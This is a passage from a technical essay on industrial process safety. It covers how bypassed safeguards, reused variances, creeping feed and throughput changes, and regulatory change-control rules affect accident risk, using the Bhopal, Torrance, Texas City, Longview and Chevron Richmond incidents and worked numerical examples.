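Suppose a reactor has an automatic trip that cuts off the feed if the temperature gets too high. The trip's sensor has begun to give false readings, and the trip can't work during the four hours it takes to replace the sensor. The supervisor first writes down the reason for bypassing the trip. A faulty sensor is a good reason, but "the trip keeps stopping the reactor" is a poor one, because the reactor may really be too hot.

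While the trip is bypassed, another safeguard has to replace it. Here an operator with no other duties watches a second thermometer, which has its own sensor, and closes the feed valve by hand if the reading reaches a stated temperature. A manager outside the shift approves the arrangement after checking which other safeguards on the unit are already out of service.

The approval lasts a fixed number of hours, after which the crew either restores the trip or shuts down the reactor. Any extension needs a new assessment. While the trip is bypassed, a tag hangs on the switch and the bypass stays on a list in the control room. At each shift change, the outgoing operator goes through the list with the incoming one, who is named as responsible for the thermometer. When the trip is restored, a technician simulates a high temperature and checks that the feed valve closes. Checking only the switch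 could miss a new sensor that was wired wrongly. A second person confirms the test before the supervisor takes the bypass off the list.

Shutting down is not always safer than a bypass, because restarting the reactor has its own risks. Comparing the two risks gives a basis for the bypass's time limit. In this invented example, dangerous overheating occurs 0.1 times a year in steady running, the trip fails one time in 100, and a restart causes overheating one time in 20. Stopping for the repair carries an accident risk of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Running without the trip adds 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099 accidents a year, which reaches 0.0005 after about 44 hours. If the operator at the thermometer catches nine cases in ten, the added rate falls to 0.009 a year and the two risks are equal after about 20 days. The four-hour job is well within both limits, but a month-long bypass exceeds them.

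### What a 5% bypass does to the numbers

Suppose staff bypass a safeguard for 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, and it fails on 1 demand in 100 when in service. If demands are equally likely at all times, it fails on

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or about 6 demands in 100. The bypass accounts for five of the six, so buying better equipment would hardly help. A safeguard ten times as reliable would still fail on about 5 demands in 100.

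With two such safeguards, the result depends on whether the bypasses overlap:

| Bypasses | Chance that both safeguards fail on a demand |
|---|---|
| None (the design figure) | 0.01% |
| 5% each, never at the same time | 0.11% |
| 5% each, independent of each other | 0.35% |
| 5% each, always together | 5% |

The last figure is 500 times the design figure. It applies if, for example, crews disable both safeguards for the same job. A rule against bypassing both at once would cut the independent figure by about two-thirds, even if the work took just as long.

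The assumption about demands is often too optimistic. Crews may bypass a trip during start-up because it would stop the plant before conditions have settled, but that is also when the plant is most likely to need the trip. If half of all demands occur during the 5% of the time when the safeguard is off, it fails on about half of all demands.

### From a week to a year

Repeatedly extending a bypass can hide the total risk, just as a series of small modifications can. If a safeguard faces a demand once in ten years, a manager who extends its bypass by a week accepts about a 0.2% chance of a demand in that week. Each further request looks no worse than the last, but over 52 of them the chance of a demand is nearly 10%. Goff and colleagues report a similar point from the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, that a few more hours of running after a safety system fails add little risk, but it is hard to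 know how long the fault will last, and the longer it does, the more normal it seems.

People at their offshore workshops described how this happens. Companies keep repairing old equipment until they can no longer find spares or anyone who can do the work, and they often discover this only when the equipment breaks down. They then rely on a patch or workaround until the repair can be made. Some workarounds stay because the right people are not available to remove them. Meanwhile, staff who know why a workaround is there move on. Those who join the crew later may never have seen the plant without it, so they have little reason to ask when it will end.

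### Bhopal: four safeguards out at once

The plant at Bhopal stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid that is used to make insecticide and gives off heat when it reacts with water. *Bhopal* (1985), an article in an IChemE bulletin, summarises the investigation by Union Carbide, the plant's American parent company, and dates most of the steps by which the MIC tank lost its protection.

In June 1984 staff shut down the refrigeration that kept the MIC at around 0°C, and it warmed to between 15 and 20°C. The high-temperature alarm then needed resetting for the warmer tank, but staff disconnected it instead. On 23 October the plant stopped making MIC, and staff put the pump of the scrubber, a tower that neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda, on standby, so someone had to start it by hand. The flare, which burned waste gas, was also out of service for maintenance. According to the article,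 the date that work began is unknown.

One tank still held 41 tonnes of MIC, though with production stopped it may have seemed reasonable to leave these systems off. On 2 December water entered the tank, probably between 450 and 900 kg. At 10.20 that evening the tank's pressure was 1.1 bar. The shift changed at 10.45, and at 11.00 the new operator read 1.7 bar. The normal range was 1.1 to 2.7 bar, so the operator saw no cause for concern. Nobody knows whether the previous shift had passed on the earlier reading, which would have shown that the pressure had risen by more than half in 40 minutes. Soon after midnight the pressure exceeded the gauge's maximum and the safety valve opened.

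The article attributes the scale of the disaster to the "incremental degradation of previously well designed safety measures". Union Carbide had an interest in that conclusion, which defends the design and blames how people ran the plant. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) independently supports the facts about the equipment and adds that the flare was under repair because of corroded pipe. It is less clear how much each safeguard would have helped. The National Academies expected a working scrubber to neutralise "at least some portion" of the vapour. Refrigeration would have acted earlier, by slowing the reaction before there was much vapour to treat.

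### Torrance: an approval used twice

Staff at Bhopal left safeguards off. Managers at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, reused a temporary permission that had worked three years earlier. CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) reconstructs both uses of the permission.

The refinery's catalytic cracker had a hydrocarbon side and an air side, and mixing their contents could cause an explosion. In standby, two safeguards kept them apart. Powdered catalyst piled on a closed valve blocked the path between the two sides, and steam kept the reactor at a higher pressure than the distillation column so that hydrocarbons could not flow back from the column. A precipitator downstream of the air side cleaned the waste gas with electrically charged plates. It made sparks in normal use and stayed switched on in standby.

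In 2012 a turbine on the air side would not restart, and workers had to go inside it. Company rules normally required a solid metal plate in the pipe on each side, but fitting one at the inlet meant removing a section of pipe. Engineers instead wrote a "variance", an approved departure from the rules, which relied on closed valves and a steam flow of at least 2,000 pounds (about 900 kg) an hour. They had agreed that the job also needed the catalyst plug, but the variance did not mention the plug. Nobody had calculated the steam figure, though the job went well.

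The turbine failed again in February 2015. A manager took the old variance to five colleagues one at a time for approval, and none of them asked whether the unit was in the same condition. It was not:

| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst on the closed valve | Built up and held | Leaked away within minutes |
| Main steam flow during the work | About 6,500–7,000 pounds an hour | About 7,500 pounds an hour |
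| Pressure in the distillation column | About half the 2015 figure | About 8.5 psi (0.6 bar) |

The crew in 2015 used slightly more steam than the crew in 2012 and nearly four times the written minimum, but it was not enough because two maintenance jobs were overdue. The valve had run for more than six years, although the company's document assumed four to five between overhauls, and the catalyst had worn a gap of about 16 square inches in it. A heat exchanger due for cleaning in September 2013 had stayed in service because an isolation valve would not close. The exchanger was leaking light hydrocarbons into the column and raising the pressure there. The company had not assessed the worn valve's longer run as a change, so no assessment linked it to a variance that depended on that valve.

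On the morning of 18 February, steam was pouring from a flange that workers had opened. A manager wrote in his meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The work went on, and a supervisor told an operator who doubted the steam figure that the engineers had looked at it. To let workers approach the flange, the control room cut the main steam flow from about 20,000 pounds an hour to 7,500. Hydrocarbons then flowed back through the worn valve to the precipitator, which exploded at 8.48. Four contract workers sought first aid for injuries suffered while running away. A large piece of debris landed close to tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

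CSB's *US Chemical Safety Board finds multiple safety deficiencies* criticises the lack of an MOC review or hazard analysis for the work and compares it with the 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. In its full report, CSB advises companies to put departures from procedure through MOC and, before reusing one, to check that the original conditions and technical assumptions still hold. That check is much easier if the first approval records them as measurements. The Torrance variance could have required the reactor pressure to exceed the column's by a stated amount, and the crew would then have had to measure the difference. The crew could meet a steam flow requirement even when that flow no longer provided the intended protection.

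The refinery stayed in standby partly because managers believed that a full shutdown could expose workers to greater hazards. This can be true, as the reactor example shows, but they made the comparison without analysing how the loss of the catalyst plug had changed the hazards of standby.

### Texas City: temporary trailers for 30 years

An expiry date does not help if a new temporary change replaces each one that expires. In 2005 an overfilled distillation column at BP's Texas City refinery released flammable material through a vent, and a vehicle with its engine running ignited the cloud. The explosion killed 15 people and injured nearly 200. Temporary trailers near the column housed maintenance workers from a nearby, unrelated unit, and Goff and colleagues attribute the high death toll to these trailers.

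The refinery had put trailers in that area during maintenance shutdowns for 30 years, and according to Goff and colleagues, nobody had questioned the practice. Company policy allowed trailers within 350 feet (107 metres) of hazardous equipment if a risk assessment supported the particular case. This time, the assessors lacked some of the necessary competence and tended to confirm what they already believed.

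Even a competent assessment of one shutdown could have made the practice look safer than it was. The same unit had released vapour clouds at least six times in the previous ten years. If trailers stood there for two months each year (an invented figure), the expected number of releases during one stay would be 0.6 × 2/12 = 0.1, and over 30 years it would be three. Not every cloud ignites, but an assessor who treats the location as occupied for part of every year will ask for a greater distance from the unit than one who considers a single stay.

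### Longview: 43 weeks with a tank unfit for service

A temporary condition can also begin without any approval. Nippon Dynawave Packaging's paper mill in Longview, Washington, stored white liquor, a hot caustic liquid that breaks wood chips down into pulp, in a steel tank built in 1987. In July 2025 an inspection contractor found the lower walls thinner than the minimum safe thickness and reported that, without repair, the tank was not "fit for continued service". CSB's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026), an August update, reports that the company went on using the tank normally for the next ten months. The contractor inspected it again from outside in October and February, and both times found large areas still too thin. The company did not inspect the inside, repair the walls or limit how full the tank could be. On 26 May 2026 the tank burst and killed 11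 employees.

The industry standard gives an owner in this position three options, which are to repair the tank, lower its liquid level or retire it. Lowering the level works because the liquid's outward pressure stretches the wall with a stress of roughly

stress = ρ*ghD* / 2*t*

where ρ is the liquid's density, *g* is gravity, *h* is the depth of liquid above that point, *D* is the tank's diameter and *t* is the wall's thickness. If a wall near the bottom has only 80% of the thickness it needs for a full tank, the depth must come down to about 80% as well.

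A limit of this kind would have been hardest to keep on the night of the accident. The mill needed the tank partly to hold liquor when another unit stopped unexpectedly. At about 1.55 a.m. a fault developed in the unit that used the liquor, and by 4.08 liquor was flowing into the tank but not out. By 6.22 the tank was about 90% full. It failed at 7.09, while maintenance workers were in the shops around its courtyard, waiting for their morning meetings. A former engineer told CSB that the tank was put there because "that was the available area".

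Investigators have not finished, but on 20 November the state regulator, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, published its findings in *Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties* (2026). It concluded that the pressure of the liquid had exceeded the strength of the thinning walls, and that emails and internal documents showed the company had discussed its options without acting on them. It cited 75 violations and imposed a penalty of $9.2 million. Forty-three of the violations are for the same failure, one for each week the tank stayed in use after the first report. This unusual count treats each week of delay as a new decision to accept the risk.

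The company can appeal within 15 working days of receiving the citation, according to PaperAge's *L&I Publishes Damning Report After 6-Month Investigation of Nippon Dynawave Tank Rupture* (2026). OPB's *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines* (2026) reports that the state attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation and that CSB's full report is expected in spring 2027. In August, CSB was still determining why the tank failed and also looking at how the mill managed change.

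### Operational risk assessments offshore

Offshore operators use a formal operational risk assessment (ORA) to decide whether they can keep producing with a degraded safeguard and what extra measures they need. If a fire pump fails, they might continue production under an ORA for two weeks with a hired pump on deck. This is sensible for a short period until the repair, and it requires someone to record the weakness.

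*Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) reports that HSE found in its KP4 inspections that ORAs can stay in force for long periods and overlap. Workshop participants told Goff and colleagues that this happens partly because repairs wait for spare parts or skilled people, and the work seems less urgent once a fix is in place. They also said that some companies write ORAs instead of repairing obsolete equipment, or to manage a maintenance backlog. When Goff and Holroyd tried a new review method at three energy sites, one gap they found was a lack of rules on overriding trips in the ORA procedure.

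The longer ORAs stay open, the more they overlap. The average number in force equals the number opened per month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. A platform that opens four a month and closes each after a month has about four in force, which make six possible pairs. If shortages stretch the average to six months, it has about 24 in force and 276 pairs. Anyone checking how the ORAs interact then has 46 times as many pairs to consider, even though engineers are writing them at the same rate and each may be as good as before.

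### Counting what is still open

Gyenes reproduces 21 early-warning indicators from 2015 guidance by the IChemE Safety Centre. Several of them track temporary conditions: short-term deviations affecting safety-critical elements (the most important safeguards), MOCs still open on those elements, approved deferrals of their maintenance, and temporary operating procedures still in use.

The number of open bypasses can stay level while the plant becomes less safe. A count of ten is the same whether all of them began this week or eight are over a year old, so a company also needs to track the age of each bypass, the number of extensions and how many are past their time limit. It should measure age from the day the safeguard first went out of service, because otherwise staff can make an old bypass look new by closing the form and opening another.

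The number of hours a safeguard is bypassed matters more than the number of bypass forms. If a safeguard has three bypasses in a year, lasting 8, 30 and 400 hours, it is bypassed for 438 hours, or 5% of the year, and the longest bypass accounts for 91% of that time. Shortening the longest bypass to 30 hours would reduce the bypassed share of the year to 0.8%. The safeguard would then fail on fewer than 2 demands in 100, down from about 6. Totals for single safeguards don't show when bypasses of different safeguards overlap, which requires the methods that add up impaired safeguards across the plant.

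The indicator for deferred maintenance covers only deferrals that someone has approved after a risk assessment. If a company received a report like the one at Longview and neither repaired the tank nor formally postponed the repair, the indicator would miss the delay. To catch it, the company would have to measure the delay from the day the inspector's report arrives.

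## Design basis and operating envelope: how far a plant has moved and from where

The inspection contractor at Longview could report that the tank was unfit for service because engineers had already calculated how thick its walls needed to be. That figure is part of the plant's design basis, which is the set of recorded conditions, assumptions and limits for which engineers designed a system and showed it to be safe. For a tank, these include the density and depth of the liquid, the strength of the steel and the expected corrosion. The operating envelope is the range of temperature, pressure, flow, composition and other conditions within which a plant may run. It should fit inside the design basis with a margin.

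### Limits inside limits

An invented steel vessel that holds hot, sulphurous oil might have these temperature limits:

| Limit | Highest temperature | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operating range | 340°C | Operators adjust the controls |
| Integrity operating window | 350°C | The wall corrodes faster than the inspection plan assumes |
| Safe operating limit | 380°C | Operators must carry out a fixed response, such as cutting the heat |
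| Design limit | 400°C | The original calculations no longer show that the vessel will hold |

The safe operating limit is set below the design limit because sensors have errors and any response takes time. An integrity operating window is a narrower set of limits that controls slow damage such as corrosion and wear. Running above these limits thins the vessel's metal faster than the designers expected, though it does not endanger the vessel that day.

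Suppose the wall is 15 mm thick. It needs 12 mm to hold the design pressure of 20 bar, and the other 3 mm is an allowance for corrosion. At 340°C the oil removes 0.1 mm a year, so the allowance lasts 30 years, but at 365°C it removes 0.3 mm a year and the allowance lasts ten. Throughout those ten years the vessel stays at least 15 degrees below its safe operating limit, so no trip or high-temperature alarm set at that limit would activate.

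After 14 years at 365°C, the wall has thinned to 10.8 mm. As with the tank at Longview, the pressure the wall can hold falls in proportion to its thickness, so the vessel can now hold only 10.8/12 of its design pressure, or 18 bar. The documents still give 20 bar, and the relief valve still opens at 20 bar. Somebody has to measure the wall to find the problem, because checking the operating pressure against the documents will not reveal it.

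The Major Accident Hazards Bureau's *Risk Management and Enforcement on Ageing Hazardous Sites*, a good-practice report for European inspectors, advises companies to list each safety-critical item with its operating limits and minimum performance, and to manage it according to its known rate of damage. The report says that inspectors in many countries routinely find equipment specifications and drawings missing or incomplete. Without these records, nobody can tell how far the plant has moved from its design.

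A recorded limit can also be wrong. In 2010 a nearly forty-year-old heat exchanger burst at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and killed seven employees. Hot hydrogen had been damaging its steel undetected for years. Tesoro had judged the danger from published industry curves. The CSB found these curves unreliable because they drew on past experience that may not have reflected actual operating conditions.

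### Leaving the design basis without a modification

Raising throughput may need no new equipment, only opening a valve a little further. But engineers size a relief valve for the largest flow it might have to release, and higher throughput can increase that flow. The relief valve may then be too small to stop the pressure rising, even though it still opens at the right pressure and passes its tests.

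More frequent start-ups can also use up a design allowance. If designers allowed for 200 cycles of heating and cooling over 20 years and the plant restarts 25 times a year, it reaches 200 in eight years. A troubled unit can use up its cycles much faster. One at Grangemouth had 19 attempted start-ups in 11 weeks. The Major Accident Hazards Bureau lists this kind of stress and operation beyond design limits among the causes of deterioration, and warns that even young plants can deteriorate.

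A plant can depart from its design basis without exceeding any written limit. For example, designers may have set a maximum temperature to allow for occasional peaks but calculated corrosion from a lower average. If operators then run at the maximum all year, the corrosion calculation no longer applies.

A change of feed is harder to notice, because the equipment and the control settings can stay exactly as they were.

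### Chevron Richmond: more sulphur, one crude at a time

On 6 August 2012 a pipe burst in a crude oil distillation unit at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), the escaping oil formed a vapour cloud that engulfed 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes after the release. Eighteen of them escaped just before it ignited. The other, a refinery firefighter, was inside a fire engine and escaped through the flames in his protective clothing. Six employees had minor injuries, and about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

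The pipe carried light gas oil, one of the streams that the unit separates from crude oil. Sulphur compounds in hot oil react with iron and gradually thin steel pipes, a process called sulfidation corrosion. More sulphur and higher temperatures speed it up. Steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast as steel with more, and the 52-inch section that burst had only 0.01%.

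The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013) describes three changes that made corrosion more likely. In 1984 about 85% of the refinery's feed was Alaskan crude with 1% sulphur. Chevron then bought more foreign crude, and by 2012 the sulphur content had risen by nearly 85%, including a jump of 32% between 1998 and 1999. In 1991 the refinery stopped using some equipment that had removed hydrogen sulphide, the most corrosive sulphur compound, from this stream. Between 1992 and 2002 the temperature of the stream rose from 625°F to 680°F (329°C to 360°C).

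Nobody carried out an MOC review when the equipment went out of service in 1991. Chevron reviewed each new crude for general operating problems but not for sulfidation corrosion, and no review covered the rising trend. The sulphur in the blended feed stayed below the crude unit's design basis throughout, so anyone who compared a new blend with that limit would have found it acceptable.

Checking the total against a fixed limit, as advised earlier, is not always enough. Richmond stayed within its limit on sulphur in the feed, but that limit could not by itself protect this pipe, because corrosion there also depended on temperature and on the equipment that removed hydrogen sulphide. An integrity operating window for the pipe would have had to cover sulphur and temperature together, and someone would have had to recalculate it after 1991.

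The pipe section began with a wall 0.322 inches (8.2 mm) thick. Inspectors measured it only once, in 2002, when it had lost about 33% of that thickness in 26 years. It lost another 57% of the original thickness in the next ten years. The average loss therefore rose by a factor of 4.5, from about 0.1 mm a year to almost 0.5 mm. Industry default values put the minimum safe thickness at 0.11 inches (2.8 mm). An engineer who projected the earlier average forward from 2002 would have expected the section to reach that minimum around 2028, but at the later average it did so around 2008.

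The Board did not separate the effects of the three changes. The loss of the hydrogen sulphide equipment and much of the rise in sulphur came before the 2002 measurement, so the average up to 2002 may already have hidden a faster recent rate.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the industry's piping inspection code required an MOC review of the rising sulphur. California's workplace regulator issued citations after the fire, but none for failing to do this review.

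A review might not have been enough, because some of Chevron's specialists already knew about the danger. In 2002 an employee noticed the higher temperature and recommended more inspection. An inspector then found the thinned section and recommended replacing it during the 2007 shutdown. Managers praised this work as "a save", but in 2007 they did not replace the section or add it to the list of points for regular inspection. Specialists made at least six recommendations in the ten years before the fire. In 2011 the team planning the next shutdown rejected a replacement based on measurements from elbows in the pipe, which are less prone to this corrosion. The elbow next to the failed section contained 0.16% silicon and had thinned much less.

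A nearly identical unit at Chevron's El Segundo refinery had the same corrosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In Cooperation with Cal/OSHA, CSB Releases Technical Report on Corrosion* reports that a pipe sample from there had lost up to 60% of its wall thickness.

### Ten increases of 5%

An 85% rise in sulphur spread evenly over 28 years is only about 2.2% a year. Apart from the jump in 1999, a reviewer comparing each year with the one before might have seen little to worry about.

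The baseline matters in the same way for deliberate changes. Suppose a plant starts with a flow of 100 tonnes an hour and raises it by 5% ten times. In an emergency, the whole flow would have to escape through a relief valve that can release 150 tonnes an hour.

| Increase | New flow (tonnes an hour) | Change from previous flow | Change from original flow | Spare relief capacity (tonnes an hour) |
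|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105.0 | 5% | 5% | 45.0 |
| 4th | 121.6 | 5% | 22% | 28.4 |
| 8th | 147.7 | 5% | 48% | 2.3 |
| 9th | 155.1 | 5% | 55% | −5.1 |
| 10th | 162.9 | 5% | 63% | −12.9 |

Ten successive 5% increases raise the flow by 63%, not 50%, because each applies to a larger flow (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A reviewer who compares each request with the previous flow sees a 5% increase every time and has no more reason to refuse the ninth request than the first.

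Comparing the flow with its original value shows the trend, but whether an increase is acceptable depends only on the distance to the limit. If the valve is rated for 170 tonnes an hour, all ten increases would be acceptable, but if it is rated for 110, the second would already be too much. The original baseline is still useful when nobody has worked out the limit, because a 63% increase is a good reason to do so.

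A plant usually has several limits, and it may not reach them in the order people expect. The pressure lost to friction in pipes grows roughly with the square of the flow, so after ten increases it is about 2.7 times what it was. A pump or a pipe could become inadequate before the relief valve does.

### Nuclear plants: a moving baseline and a shrinking allowance

Since 1962, 10 CFR 50.59 has let American nuclear operators make some changes without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule's text as of July 2026, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, allows this only if the change does not alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence and meets none of eight criteria. Operators assess changes mainly against the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses that show it can withstand specified accidents.

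Four of the criteria apply if the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two apply if it would make possible a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two apply if it would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, or depart from the methods of analysis in the report.

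The operator must use the report "as updated", which under the rule includes changes evaluated since the last update. The baseline therefore moves with every change, even before anyone revises the document. The rule does not require a running total, so updating the report does not reset one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced the present criteria, explains that decisions need complete and accurate information. Operators of research and other non-power reactors, who do not have to submit updates, must judge changes against "the existing facility, not the facility as originally described".

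On its own, this would allow the ten increases of 5%. For radiation doses, the NRC added a limit that gets tighter as the plant approaches it. If the calculated dose from an accident is *d* and the regulatory limit is *L*, a single change may add at most

0.1 × (*L* − *d*)

and for some accidents the total must also stay below a lower guideline. In one of the NRC's examples the dose to the thyroid at the site boundary is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 300. Without a lower guideline, the first change could add 27.5 rem. The next could add only 24.75, and after ten changes of the maximum size the dose would be about 204 rem. However many changes follow, it never reaches 300. If each change could instead use 10% of the original margin, the tenth would reach the limit exactly.

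The dose in this example has still risen eightfold without the NRC approving any of the steps beforehand. Splitting an increase can also change whether it needs approval. In the NRC's notice, an increase from 25 to 65 rem needs approval because the 40 rem rise is more than the permitted 27.5. But two unrelated changes, adding 25 rem and then 15, would each pass the dose test. The NRC could add them up afterwards, since operators must report their changes at least every 24 months.

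Some operators objected that an improvement would restrict their later changes, and under this formula it can. If a plant cuts a calculated dose from 60 rem to 30, the next change may add only 27 rem, so the plant would need approval to return to 60. Although a moving baseline can hide a deterioration, in this case it helps preserve an improvement.

Accident frequency and equipment reliability have no such formula. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted industry guidance that an effect need not count as an increase if it is too small or uncertain to show that the probability has changed. Twenty changes of that size could add up to a clear increase. The NRC did set some limits. For example, a change may not turn an accident that operators do not expect during the plant's life into one that they do. Any change that invalidates a specific commitment to redundancy or separation also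 needs approval. A shared pressure sensor like the one in the earlier example would need approval if the plant had committed to separate sensors.

An operator could also gain margin by changing the calculation. If the calculated dose is 204 rem and a new computer model gives 120 rem for the same plant, the remaining margin grows from 96 rem to 180 and the permitted increase nearly doubles, with no change to the equipment. The rule therefore requires approval for a new method unless the NRC has already approved it for that use. An operator may alter part of the existing method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same.

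The NRC has proposed loosening both parts of this arrangement. The rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase in frequency or likelihood is minimal. It would also let operators with an acceptable programme for checking their models make method changes that now need the NRC's review. Comments were due by 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major reactor rule finalised under the same presidential order.

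Quantitative results could make small increases easier to add up, provided operators keep a running total. Letting companies choose their methods is riskier for the baseline, because a company that wants the margin would also have more control over how to calculate it.

### A cap on total risk

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers a different group of changes, which operators submit for approval with a risk calculation. The guide measures risk by core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage the reactor's fuel. It treats an increase of less than one in a million per year as very small. An increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 may be acceptable if the plant's total stays below about one in 10,000, but the NRC would not normally accept an increase above one in 100,000. Limits ten times lower apply to accidents that release a large amount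 of radioactive material early.

Under the guide, operators should also track the cumulative effect of their changes. Twenty changes that each add 0.8 in a million would add 16 in a million, more than the NRC would normally accept from a single change. When an operator updates the risk model, that 16 in a million becomes part of the plant's baseline and the allowance for further changes resets, but the cap on the total stays the same, so the update creates no extra room beneath it.

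During the 1999 rulemaking, some people suggested using these numbers for 10 CFR 50.59 as well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined, partly because it had written the guide for changes that its own staff would review, and partly because the guide includes severe accidents beyond the design basis.

### Aircraft and medical devices

Under 14 CFR 21.101, the American rule for changed aircraft and other aviation products, a manufacturer must normally show that a changed design meets the safety standards in force when it applies for approval. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that the change is not significant, the manufacturer may use older standards, though none older than those listed in the product's type certificate, the official approval of its design. To decide, the FAA considers the change together with all previous relevant design changes. Under its guidance, it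 counts changes made since the certificate last moved to newer standards. If an aircraft has become 15% and then 10% heavier since then, the FAA treats a further 5% as an increase of about 30%. Revising the drawings does not reset the count, which restarts only after the manufacturer has shown that the design meets newer standards and the certificate has moved to them.

Many medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k) clearance, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A later change needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, manufacturers should compare the changed device with the most recently cleared version and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then. If a manufacturer decides that no submission is necessary, it records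 its reasons in its own files, and the last cleared version remains the baseline until the FDA clears a new one. Because each clearance is itself a comparison with an earlier device, a long series of cleared versions can still end up far from the first, even if each is close to the one before it.

### When a new baseline is justified

A baseline can become misleading once equipment is replaced. After the fire, Chevron replaced the Richmond pipe with steel containing about 9% chromium, which resists sulfidation much better. Corrosion rates from the old carbon steel pipe would poorly predict how long the new one will last, and a reviewer who relied on them might reject a harmless change of feed.

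A new baseline requires a full analysis of the plant in its present condition, including the parts that nobody has proposed to change. In the relief valve example, engineers who did this after the eighth increase would recalculate the flow that the valve might have to release, then check the pumps, pipes and trips at 147.7 tonnes an hour and measure any wear from the higher flow. They would find that only 2.3 tonnes an hour of relief capacity remained, and the ninth request would fail at once.

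If an engineer changes the flow on the data sheet from 140.7 to 147.7 without a new analysis, the sheet will be correct, but only as a record of how the plant runs now. The next reviewer needs that record, and the NRC has good reason to insist that it be correct. However, the reviewer may also take the new figure as evidence that someone has found this flow safe. One way to tell a new analysis from a paperwork update is to ask whether the work could have ended with an instruction to reduce the flow.

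Companies can also replace equipment without a full analysis. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board said Chevron chose the new steel without a documented review of safer alternatives, and thought such a review might have favoured stainless steel. The new pipe was clearly better than the old one, but this again compares the plant with its previous state.

How often a company should repeat the full analysis depends on how fast the plant changes. The Major Accident Hazards Bureau suggests reviewing the design of a complex, high-hazard plant perhaps once a year and that of a simple, well-established one perhaps every five years, the same interval as the American hazard analysis update. If the flow in the example rises by 5% a year, it will be about 28% higher after five years. A review after the fifth increase would find the plant safe at 127.6 tonnes an hour, but by the next review, five years later,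 the flow would be 162.9. When the engineers approve the plant, they therefore also have to record that the flow must not exceed 150 tonnes an hour, so that whoever reviews the ninth increase can check the new flow against that limit.

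## Periodic revalidation of the hazard analysis

American law requires companies to have a team update and revalidate the process hazard analysis (PHA) for the whole process at least every five years. Under the rule in the eCFR, the team needs expertise in engineering and operations, at least one employee who knows the process, and someone who knows the study method. The company must also keep every PHA and revalidation for the life of the process, so a team should be able to trace any safeguard back to the study that first relied on it.

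Companies do not have to update the process hazard analysis (PHA) each time they change the plant. Primatech's *Regulatory Requirements and Expectations for PHA Revalidation* (2012) explains that OSHA expected management of change (MOC) to give enough protection until the next revalidation. A plant that makes 60 changes in five years may therefore have 60 separate assessments and a PHA that includes none of the changes. Revalidation is the main occasion when the law requires the same people to consider all 60 changes, although the rule does not tell them to assess the combined effect. Primatech lists a large cumulative number of changes among the reasons a company may need to revalidate sooner.

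### Collecting the changes

OSHA described what it expects in a 1998 letter to a law firm, *Steps for updating and revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis (PHA)*. In Primatech's summary, the team should check that modifications went through MOC and appear in the PHA, and that the written information about the process is complete and correct. It should also check whether the company carried out the earlier recommendations and acted on its incident reports. OSHA encourages a check of the plant itself but does not require one. Its letters interpret the rule and cannot add obligations to it.

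To find changes that never went through MOC, Frank and Whittle (2001), in *Revalidating Process Hazard Analyses*, use purchasing records and incident reports as well as interviews and maintenance records. For example, an order for a different grade of gasket can reveal a change that the fitter regarded as a repair.

For each change, the team then checks whether the causes, consequences and safeguards listed in the affected part of the PHA are still right. *Best Practices for PHA Revalidations* (Bridges, Tew and Massello, 2018) advises reviewing the changes one at a time and then together, because accumulated changes can create hazards that were not possible at the time of each individual review.

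Reviewing the changes together can be a much bigger job. Sixty changes make 1,770 possible pairs, which would take 59 hours at two minutes each. If the leader first sorts the changes by the safeguard or limit they affect, and they fall evenly into 12 groups of five, only 120 pairs remain within the groups, which would take four hours. Which pairs get reviewed depends on how the leader sorts the changes. In the earlier example, the larger pump and the nitrogen on the storage tank belong to different pieces of equipment, so they are grouped together only if the leader sorts by the pipe whose rating they both use up.

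OSHA asks about one such interaction in a questionnaire connected with its voluntary protection programme. It asks whether, after a unit's throughput changed, the next PHA team considered the adequacy of the relief system. The team does not have to do the engineering, but it should find out from technical staff whether the current calculation fits the actual throughput. In the example of ten 5% increases, this would lead the team to the relevant limit, the 150 tonnes an hour that the relief valve can release.

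### Updating the old study or starting again

A team can revise the previous PHA or do a new one, which engineers call a redo. Usage varies, and AIChE (2013), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, keeps the word "revalidation" for the revision, but a company can meet the legal duty either way. Bridges and colleagues, who are consultants, add an intermediate option:

| Approach | When they recommend it | What the team does |
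|---|---|---|
| Update | The previous PHA is thorough and the MOC system is strong | Revises the entries that changes or incidents have affected |
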